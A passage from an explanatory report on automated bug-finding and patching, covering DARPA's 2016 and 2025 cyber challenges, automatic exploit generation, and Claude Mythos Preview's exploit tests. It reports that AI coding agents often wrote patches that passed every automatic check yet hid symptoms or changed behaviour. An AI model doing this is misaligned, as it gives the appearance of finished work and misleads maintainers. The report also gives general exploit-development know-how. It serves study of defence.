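Price and colleagues conclude from the final that a defender should generally patch early if attackers can prove flaws in many of the programs, but wait for a successful attack before responding if they can prove flaws in only a few. Attackers exploited 20 of the 82 challenge sets, so Price and colleagues conclude that waiting would have scored higher.

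The break-even calculation supports this rule but suggests that the threshold depends on the defender. If attacks last 13 rounds and every patch works, patching everything is worthwhile once rivals exploit about 15% of programs. With Mechanical Phish's rate of withdrawn and broken patches, the threshold rises to about 27%. The actual share was 24%, so early patching could make sense for a machine with reliable patches but be a mistake for one without them.

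A machine that waits for an attack before patching must also respond when a patch performs badly. One team that Price and colleagues interviewed had a machine that generally patched only after signs that a rival had broken in. At the last minute, the team had removed the code for responding to poor availability, so the machine left patches in place even when they reduced a program's score to zero. Another team's machine patched half its programs whether or not anyone had attacked them. When a patch performed badly, it usually submitted a new one, which took the program offline for another round.

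A similar calculation should apply to AI models, though Price and colleagues don't discuss them. The lost availability would be over-refusal, where the model turns down legitimate requests, and a broad defence would have to prevent enough harm to justify those refusals.

### General hardening and targeted fixes

A patch can correct a particular flaw, or it can make a program harder to exploit, whatever its flaws. For the label printer, a targeted patch would cut long names to 32 characters. General hardening might leave the flaw in place and add a check that stops the program if an overflow has changed which instructions it will run next. A long name would still crash the printer, but an attacker couldn't use it to take control.

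That would have failed in the qualifying event, where any crash counted as an exploit, but it could be enough in the final. Hardening was also the only option when a machine hadn't found the flaw, so it suited a policy of patching everything.

Mechanical Phish relied on hardening alone in the final. Its patches encrypted the return addresses that tell a program where to continue after finishing a task, restricted where the program could jump, and checked outgoing data for leaks. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues acknowledge that some flaws remained exploitable, though often only after a rival adapted its attack.

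The designers had hoped for targeted fixes. Price and colleagues thought that applying well-known hardening everywhere would do little to advance research, and they expected the penalties for extra memory and processor time to discourage it. But many of the programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could have reduced their availability to zero. To give teams some room, DARPA's build process padded each program with a PDF file and a calculation that read it. Most programs needed neither, and teams could learn in practice sessions that removing them freed enough memory and time to add hardening.

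Most of the programs DARPA supplied lacked standard speed optimisations. Mechanical Phish added some to offset the slowdown from its defences, and its patches often caused no overall slowdown. Many of the finalists' patched programs used fewer resources than the originals, and Price and colleagues conclude that availability penalties alone can't force competitors to make targeted fixes to small programs. Real software seldom has inefficiencies that are so easy to remove, so hardening probably added less overhead in the final than it would elsewhere.

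### Which machines gained from patching

Davidson's talk includes a table of "defensive gains", divided between challenge sets that nobody exploited and sets that somebody did.

| Machine | Sets nobody exploited | Exploited sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
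| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

The slides don't explain the method, but the figures most likely compare each machine's score with what it would have scored without patching any programs. On that reading, Mechanical Phish lost 12,146 points by patching, close to the 12,613 in Team Shellphish's separate replay. Five of the seven finalists would have scored higher if they hadn't patched.

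Mayhem gained the most from defence despite ranking sixth in security. It patched only ten challenge sets and lost almost nothing on programs that nobody exploited. It patched so few partly by design, but its breakdown halfway through the game may also have prevented it from patching more.

*Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser, 2018), an account by the system's builders, reports that Xandra ranked first in security and drew the least power of any finalist. The system combined general hardening with targeted fixes where its own search had found crashes. To limit the overhead of hardening, it left jumps unchecked when it could prove mathematically that they were already safe. Davidson's slides show that it used about 10% of its computing for defence and 80% for offence.

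Xandra seems to have patched nearly everything about once, as Mechanical Phish had set out to do. In Davidson's figures, Xandra lost 13,441 points on the 62 unexploited challenge sets, and taking each of them offline once would account for 12,400. Team Shellphish had guessed instead that Xandra patched only when it detected an attack. Xandra's defensive total was still almost 14,000 points higher than Mechanical Phish's, because its patches ran better and rivals almost never got past them.

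## The AI Cyber Challenge: finding and repairing flaws with language models

Most of the 2016 finalists lost points by patching, but in the AI Cyber Challenge, patches earned more points than anything else. A correct patch earned 3 to 6 points, compared with 1 to 2 for a proof of vulnerability, and installing a patch didn't take the program offline. A machine that did nothing would have finished near third place in 2016 but would have scored zero in 2025.

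The targets were also much closer to ordinary software. The finalists received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, rather than small compiled programs on a stripped-down operating system. The projects included curl, which transfers files over the internet, and Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. Teams did not attack each other's software. They could use commercial language models, and each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits.

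Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security company that came second.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of the projects, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on old flaws, because a language model might have memorised a published flaw and its fix. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system had twelve hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to examine one set of code changes, as a developer would before accepting them. Eight of those 32 contained no planted flaw and gave the systems a chance to find real ones.

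### What earned points

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers based the scores on how much of a developer's time a correct submission would save or a wrong one would waste.

| Submission | Points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | Make the program crash or fail in some other detectable way |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | Remove the flaw and keep the program working |
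| Verdict on a warning | 0.5 to 1 | Judge whether a warning from a code-checking tool was right |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Link the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw |

Proofs, patches and verdicts earned full points if submitted immediately and half if submitted at the deadline. Wrong submissions reduced a team's total for the task, but a few wrong guesses made little difference. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 50% of the time lost 6% and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit a penalty equal to the fourth power of the share of wrong submissions, since 0.5⁴ is about 6% and 0.6⁴ is about 13%.

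### One flaw, from discovery to report

systemd starts and manages background services on most Linux computers. One of the four flaws planted in it was a double free, which means that the program could release the same piece of memory twice. By the second release, another part of the program may be using that memory, and its data can be corrupted.

To find the flaw, a system needed an input that reached it. Fuzzers can't usually run a large project as a whole, so they use harnesses, short programs that each pass inputs to one part of it. The systemd project had 47 harnesses. All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six used language models to write scripts that generated promising first inputs. Five also had models read the code and write inputs aimed at suspicious places. Three of those five split this work between one agent that tried to reach the suspicious line and another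 that tried to trigger the flaw there.

The proof was an input that made systemd crash. Memory errors don't always cause a crash, so fuzzers run programs with a sanitizer, a set of added checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. This flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times and would have accepted this one, but systems that ran their proofs only once before submitting them discarded valid ones.

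To repair a flaw, a model read the crash report, searched the code and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program and checked that the proof no longer worked. Six of the seven systems also ran the project's own tests. If any of these steps failed, the model tried again using the error messages.

The systemd flaw was hard to repair because the crash happened far from the mistake that caused it. When Zhang and colleagues later gave this flaw to coding agents in a laboratory, some patches changed the code that called a faulty memory function but not the function itself. Another patch stopped the crash by removing an instruction to release memory, but this created a memory leak, so the program would gradually use more memory than it needed. At least one finalist's system had repaired the flaw correctly.

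Most systems tested each patch against additional proofs of the flaw before submitting it, because the referee would test it against every team's proofs. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had found its own proof of the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them.

The last step was to bundle the proof with the patch. This was usually easy, since the system had written the patch in response to the proof. The seven teams submitted 99 bundles, and 91 were correct. In seven of the eight failures, the system had linked the right items but the patch didn't work.

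### Results of the final

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 over about 143 hours in August 2025. The semifinal figures below come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2025), slides by Carney, the official who ran the contest.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
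| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The slides report that teams in the final found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Those percentages use the same counts, 54 found and 43 patched, but divide them by 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the figures to 86% and 68%. In one place, its corrected announcement still gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams patched, but that share is 80%.

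In the semifinal, teams patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found, or 68%. That share rose to 80% in the final, while the share of planted flaws they found more than doubled. Better systems and models probably explain part of the improvement, but the teams also had far more money. Carney said on OpenSSF's podcast that semifinalists had only a few hundred dollars to spend on computing.

#### What a repair cost

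Carney's slides define DARPA's figure of about $152 as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so it is not the price of a patch alone.

DARPA's average of $152 per success is also difficult to reconcile with the other totals. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at that rate. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA's average may include the duplicates, since one team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

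Dividing each team's total spending by its number of correct patches gives a better idea of what a repair cost. The other columns come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Correct patches / submitted | Patch accuracy | Spending | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 / 37 | 84% | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 / 24 | 79% | $39,600 | $2,100 |
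| Theori | 210.7 | 20 / 63 | 32% | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 / 60 | 23% | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 / 11 | 100% | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 / 4 | 75% | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 / 3 | 33% | $7,800 | $7,800 |

By this measure, a correct patch cost at least ten times DARPA's average. The amounts include all of a team's other spending, such as finding the flaws and searching code that had none, so they overstate the cost of writing the patch. They are closer to what a project would pay to go from unexamined code to a working repair.

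#### Flaws nobody had planted

The systems also found zero-days, meaning real flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. DARPA announced 18 of them, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches, all for Java. Maintainers of the affected project independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days in ten projects, with patches for 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* (2026), an article for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), that independent engineers reproduced 27 issues from the contest.

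None of these sources explains the differences. The most likely reason is timing, because DARPA announced its figures while the teams' findings were still going through checks and private disclosure. Similar crashes may also have been grouped differently in each count. The list of 25 includes several similar crashes in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and another analyst might have merged some of them.

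Some of the 27 weren't security flaws. The documentation for Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any type of exception when they process a document, so the project doesn't treat an input that causes an exception as a vulnerability. Woeste suggests that future systems check a project's documentation before reporting a crash.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

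Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system's ability to keep running explains most of the gap in scores. Several of them belong to Team Atlanta, the winning team, but the other systems' records support the conclusion.

Trail of Bits and Theori competed strongly at first, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The probable cause was Wireshark, whose 47 compiled harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in total, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. Zhang and colleagues can't be certain, because teams sent the organisers only part of their logs.

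Other systems failed in less dramatic ways. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, silently failed on every task that used POI.

Mayhem could stop attacking halfway through the 2016 final and still win, but in 2025 points came only from new submissions, so a system that stopped fell further behind with every task.

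Zhang and colleagues later ran basic tools on the planted flaws to find out how difficult the flaws were. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Two coding agents, each given a proof of every flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33. They estimate that a system that applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

That estimate may overstate how well the basic tools perform. The fuzzers ran only on harnesses known to lead to a planted flaw, while the contestants had to search every harness. The laboratory tools also did not have to share computers among dozens of tasks. But the contestants missed flaws that their methods should have found, often because of an unusual build process or a full disk.

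Language models still made a large difference in finding flaws. The contestants found 22 that the laboratory fuzzing had missed, including 14 in Java, where fuzzing alone found only four of 23 flaws. For 15 of the 22, the systems had a set of recent code changes to examine, which narrowed the models' search.

Many of these flaws could be reached only by an input that met a condition, like the label printer's account number. Some conditions required a particular calculation, and others required compressed or specially encoded data. The 2016 machines used symbolic execution to find such inputs. In 2025, a model could often read the code and write a suitable input directly, though it tended to make mistakes when the input needed several steps of encryption.

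### Patches that passed every test and were still wrong

The two coding agents produced many more patches that appeared to work. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis. Three automatic checks tested whether the program still built, whether the proof still worked, and whether the program passed its functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed all three.

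Of Claude Code's 53 passing patches, 20 were wrong (38%). Of MultiRetrieval's 57, 26 were wrong (46%).

Some patches hid the symptom of a flaw without fixing its cause. For example, when a program could get stuck in an endless loop, an agent might only limit the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. In Mongoose, a networking library, the crash reports pointed to the wrong source file, so the agents patched that file and missed the one that needed fixing.

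Other patches removed the flaw but changed what the program did. One for libavif, an image library, produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another was for Commons Compress, which unpacks archives. The patch should only have checked that links inside an archive didn't point anywhere dangerous, but it also rewrote them. The project's tests covered neither behaviour.

Claude Code wrote the patches for $119.53 in model fees, or less than $4 for each patch that survived review. Checking its patches by hand took one person about a week. When a proof is already available, checking can therefore account for most of the cost of a trustworthy repair.

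#### What the accurate teams did

In the contest itself, patch accuracy ranged from 23% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, which submitted many more patches than Shellphish, reached 84% and 79%.

These three teams checked their patches more thoroughly than the basic agents did. Team Atlanta retested each patch against all the proofs it had for the project. Trail of Bits tested against up to 15 variants of a proof and had a separate agent analyse failed attempts and suggest corrections. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. It also waited at least an hour before submitting so that it could choose from more candidates.

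It isn't clear how much each practice helped, because nobody tested them separately and Shellphish's perfect record rests on only 11 patches. Theori also tested its patches against all its proofs, yet only 32% of its submissions were correct. Zhang and colleagues trace the poor results of Theori and Fuzzing Brain mainly to bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks, which probably happened because the systems generated patches in parallel and didn't remove enough duplicates.

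Those bursts hurt Theori's score. Before the accuracy penalty, Theori had more points than Trail of Bits. The penalty took away 16.3 points and dropped it to third place, which paid $1.5 million instead of the $3 million for second.

The official count of 43 patched flaws may also be too high. The referee tested patches against proofs from every team, which is stricter than using a single proof, but a patch that changed untested behaviour could still have passed.

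#### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Later studies found similar errors. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Atlantis's developers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing all automatic checks. Choosing between patches from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six serious and complicated flaws in real software. Both had a low rate of complete repairs. Their patches often covered only some of the vulnerable code, or passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult flaws can't establish an average failure rate, and the researchers varied the quality of the information they gave the models. But the errors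 closely resemble those from 2025, so patches from better models still need independent checking.

#### One patch for five flaws

More encouragingly for defenders, three systems patched some flaws without having a proof of them. These flaws were among five overflows that the organisers had planted in Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship. All five were in the same large function and followed the same pattern, and some systems recognised the pattern and wrote one patch that fixed every instance.

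This repair stopped a whole family of attacks, but it was possible only because the flaws shared a recognisable mistake in one function.

### Nobody attacked the patches

The 2025 final measured how well machines could find and repair flaws, but it gives no direct evidence of how well those repairs would withstand an attacker. The proofs used to test a patch came from systems working on the original program. No system received a rival's patch and tried to bypass it.

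In 2016, some patches blocked every attack in one round, but rivals got past them in the next. A similar patch in 2025 could have earned full points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest might have systems attack one another's patches.

The contest also didn't measure how much it costs to turn a crash into a working exploit, or how much downtime installing a patch causes.

### What the systems have found since

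All seven teams released their code. However, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on cloud infrastructure that DARPA had shut down after the contest. They introduce a framework, also called OSS-CRS, that lets such systems run on ordinary computers and work together. After moving Atlantis to it, they found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

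OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and has published more recent results. By Woeste's count, Team Atlanta has used the framework to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more. Fuzzing Brain, whose competition code was more than 90% AI-written, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and patched 36. The team 42-b3yond-6ug has reported 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten zero-days in other software.

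These results are better evidence of practical value than the results on planted flaws, because maintainers with no stake in the contest accepted many of the findings. But the results don't give a success rate, since OpenSSF doesn't report how many false alarms the teams discarded or how much the searches cost.

Finding flaws has also become much easier since the final. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The company's own scans produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them.

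## Speed of attack and speed of repair in real software

Evidence on how quickly attackers can build working exploits and how quickly users install repairs comes from outside the contests. It includes research on automated exploits going back to 2008 and public records from 2026 of flaws that AI found in widely used software.

### What a patch gives away

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone who compares the label printer's old and new versions can see that the new one cuts names to 32 characters, and can guess that the old one fails on longer names. Users who haven't installed the patch are then worse off than before its release, because their copy still has a flaw that is no longer secret.

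Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that a machine could use a security patch to create an attack on unpatched software. They gave their system compiled copies of five Microsoft programs, each from before and after a patch. For each program, the system produced an input that triggered the flaw in the old version. This took between 28 seconds and just over six minutes per program, including the time to compare the two versions. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had published an exploit for three of the five flaws.

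Three of the inputs crashed the program, one froze the whole computer, and one read files that a web server was supposed to keep private. The system handled only flaws that Microsoft had fixed by adding a check on the input. It would not have handled a fix that gave long inputs more room in memory.

*Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by Errata Security, a company that analysed patches by hand, objects that these were not working exploits. It lists five steps between a patch and a working exploit, and argues that the system had automated only the quickest. An attacker would still have to deliver the input to the vulnerable code, gain control of the program and adapt the attack to different versions of the target.

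The objection is mostly right about the outputs. The researchers took control of the three crashing programs by repeating their attacks, but the system's own output was closer to the proofs of vulnerability that the 2025 referee accepted. Still, the post gave no more reassurance about patches. It estimated that somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of the release of a patch for a major flaw. If skilled people were already that fast, automation would matter most for the many lesser flaws that weren't worth their time.

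### Cheap exploits for small programs

Later systems did not need the patch. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, analysed 14 open-source projects and generated 16 exploits that took control of a program, two of them for zero-days. The same group at Carnegie Mellon University built the first version of Mayhem, which the group's company later developed into the 2016 winner. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), the group's review of its research, describes a trial on 52 flaws in standard Linux programs. Only five of the flaws allowed an attacker to take control. Mayhem produced exploits for four of those, taking between half a second and 28 seconds for each.

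The group then ran Mayhem on all 37,391 programs in Debian, a version of Linux. Brumley reports that it found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, from which an attacker can run other programs. This cost 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. The totals come to about $3,900 and $5,250, so the two prices probably don't cover exactly the same work. An exploit cost so much more than a bug because fewer than 2% of the bugs led to one.

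Brumley compares these prices with the $145,000 that one hacker earned at a contest by exploiting three web browsers, but the targets were very different. According to the 2014 review, tools like Mayhem could find overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not in a large program such as Internet Explorer. Some of the small programs would also have been of little use to an attacker, because outsiders cannot send them input.

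By 2025, language models could produce exploits from written descriptions of flaws. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) gave their system entries from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For each entry, the system tried to rebuild the vulnerable software, produce an exploit and write a program to check that the exploit worked. It succeeded on 428 of 841 entries, at an average of $2.77 per entry. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. In an earlier project, 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours per flaw.

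The system had a good deal of help, because many entries link to the patch and some link to a published demonstration of the flaw. Where there was a demonstration, the system was repeating somebody else's work. However, attackers can read the same links, and at a few dollars per flaw they can afford to try every entry in the catalogue.

### Mythos Preview and hard targets

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic launched Project Glasswing the same day as the announcement, giving selected companies and open-source developers access to the model to look for flaws in critical software.

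Two months later, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) returned to the question from 2008. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, they tested how well models could turn recent patches into exploits. An N-day is a flaw that is publicly known but still present on machines that haven't installed the patch.

One test used 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the code changes but not the security advisory. Mythos Preview produced a crash that proved the flaw for 14 of the 18 patches, the first after about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. It turned eight of these into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, did the same for 11 patches but built only two working exploits.

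The other test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code isn't public. Within six hours, and for about $2,200, Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws they fixed. For eight of them it also produced a full exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at a cost of $15,700. No other model produced a full exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those.

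| Work | Starting point | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brumley and colleagues | Patches for 5 Microsoft programs | 5 inputs that triggered the flaw | 28 seconds to 6 minutes each | Not reported |
| Mayhem survey | 37,391 Debian programs | 250 exploits | About 3 years of processor time in total | $21 per exploit |
| Ullah and colleagues | 841 catalogue entries | 428 reproduced flaws | Not given here | $2.77 per entry |
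| Mythos Preview, Firefox | 18 patches | 8 exploits | About 12 hours for all eight | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, Windows | 21 patches | 8 exploits | Within 6 hours for the crashes alone | About $2,000 per exploit |

The attacks further down this table are more complete and have harder targets, but neither time nor cost falls steadily. The 2008 system needed at most about six minutes for a result, while Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to produce its first Windows crash. The steps that Errata Security said a machine couldn't do are now partly automated, and the target can be a browser component or an operating system.

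The tests leave out some of an attacker's work. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript component outside the full browser. The Windows exploits required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, and they note that a real campaign needs time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They report the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so their times apply to an attacker who can run several attempts at once.

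Outside evaluations support the claim of a jump in exploitation ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, and most of them test building exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

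### From a flaw to an accepted fix

Repair has four stages: finding the flaw, writing a fix, getting the software's maintainers to accept it, and getting users to install it. AI has sped up some of these stages much more than others.

#### Finding

People are finding more flaws. The technology site Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, puts the year's total at more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. It also reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

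It is less clear whether Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws than its predecessors. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

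The file-transfer project curl was a harder test, since it had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl's code. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recounts that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability, which Epoch AI describes as low in severity. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage may be fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers' time. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

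#### Writing

A machine can now draft a fix quickly, in an average of 45 minutes in the 2025 final, but the draft still needs checking. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude from six difficult cases that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix a known flaw.

A large company can still repair many flaws in its own software. Krebs on Security (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft employs both the people who write its fixes and those who approve them, whereas most open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, who must also deal with reports from strangers.

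#### Accepting

Anthropic's public dashboard shows what happens to flaws that its models find in open-source software. These are its counts for 2 November 2026:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
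| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Human review is the first bottleneck, since outside firms have examined only about one in six candidate flaws. Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers, which avoids the wait but leaves the checking to them. Patching is the next bottleneck and holds back a larger share, since maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

That share was 6% on 22 May, when the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a post on an Openwall (2026) security mailing list. Over the next 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three a day. The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched reported flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

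VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer repairs, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings published alongside the dashboard. Just 15 of those had been added since September, while the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000. The review counts another 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but that the ledger didn't mark as fixed. Poireault (2026) reports the same criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

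A gap like the one between 217 and 629 already existed in September, when Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard and suspected that nobody had reviewed the records carefully. Another possible explanation is that the ledger lags behind the totals because it withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers have patched few of the reported flaws on either count.

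A low patch rate could mean that some reports don't deserve a fix, rather than that maintainers are slow. The outside firms' 94.2% confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to address. VulnCheck reports that the curl project decided 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. In September, among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Other reports are recent, and Anthropic says the industry usually keeps a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

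The ledger also covers only part of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products with the model and quietly patch. So the figures are good evidence of a queue at open-source projects, but we can infer little from them about large companies. In June, security researcher Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) about the lack of public detail, writing that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy".

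### The patch window

A fix protects users only once they install it. The patch window is the time between a fix's release and its installation, when attackers can learn from the patch. Users avoid this risk if they install the fix before attackers develop an exploit.

For years, exploit development was usually slow enough to give defenders a chance to patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In 2023, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear.

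Installation times vary with the software. Xiao and colleagues say that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of machines and forces a restart only on day 11. They consider this fast. The delay is partly deliberate, because updating a few machines first lets an organisation catch a patch that breaks something. The 2016 finalists also had to choose between staying exposed and going offline.

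A simple model shows why the speed of exploitation matters so much. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines and patches the same proportion of the unpatched ones each day, so that 90% of all machines are patched within seven days. The share still unpatched after *t* days is then 0.1^(*t*/7).

| Time until attackers have an exploit | Machines still unpatched |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | About 8,500 |
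| 1 day | About 7,200 |
| 7 days | 1,000 |
| 14 days | 100 |
| 30 days | About 1 |

At the same patching speed, this organisation would be almost completely safe if attackers needed a month to exploit a flaw, as they often did in Mandiant's data, but most of its machines would be exposed if attackers had an exploit in 12 hours. Real organisations also have machines that miss updates for months, which is why WannaCry could still do great damage 59 days after the patch was released.

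Open-source software has an additional gap because developers usually publish a fix in the source code before they release a new version to users. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap was 19 days. During that time attackers could read the fix but ordinary users couldn't install it. Mozilla has since moved its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

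The 2026 exploit times come from a laboratory, while the attacks they are compared with happened in 2023 or earlier. The laboratory times show what attackers with such a model could do, but real attackers may not yet be that fast. VulnCheck's exploited share has stayed steady, which gives no sign of a sudden change in what attackers choose to exploit.

Closing the window has proved difficult. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues proposed three remedies: disguising the changes in a patch, distributing the patch in encrypted form and releasing the key to everyone at once, or delivering it faster over peer-to-peer networks. Encryption leaves computers that are switched off unprotected and delays the fix for everyone else. It also wouldn't help open-source projects that publish their fixes as readable code. Errata Security expected attackers to write tools that could uncover the disguised changes,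 and thought that disguising them would make already unreliable patches worse.

### Searching first and patching last

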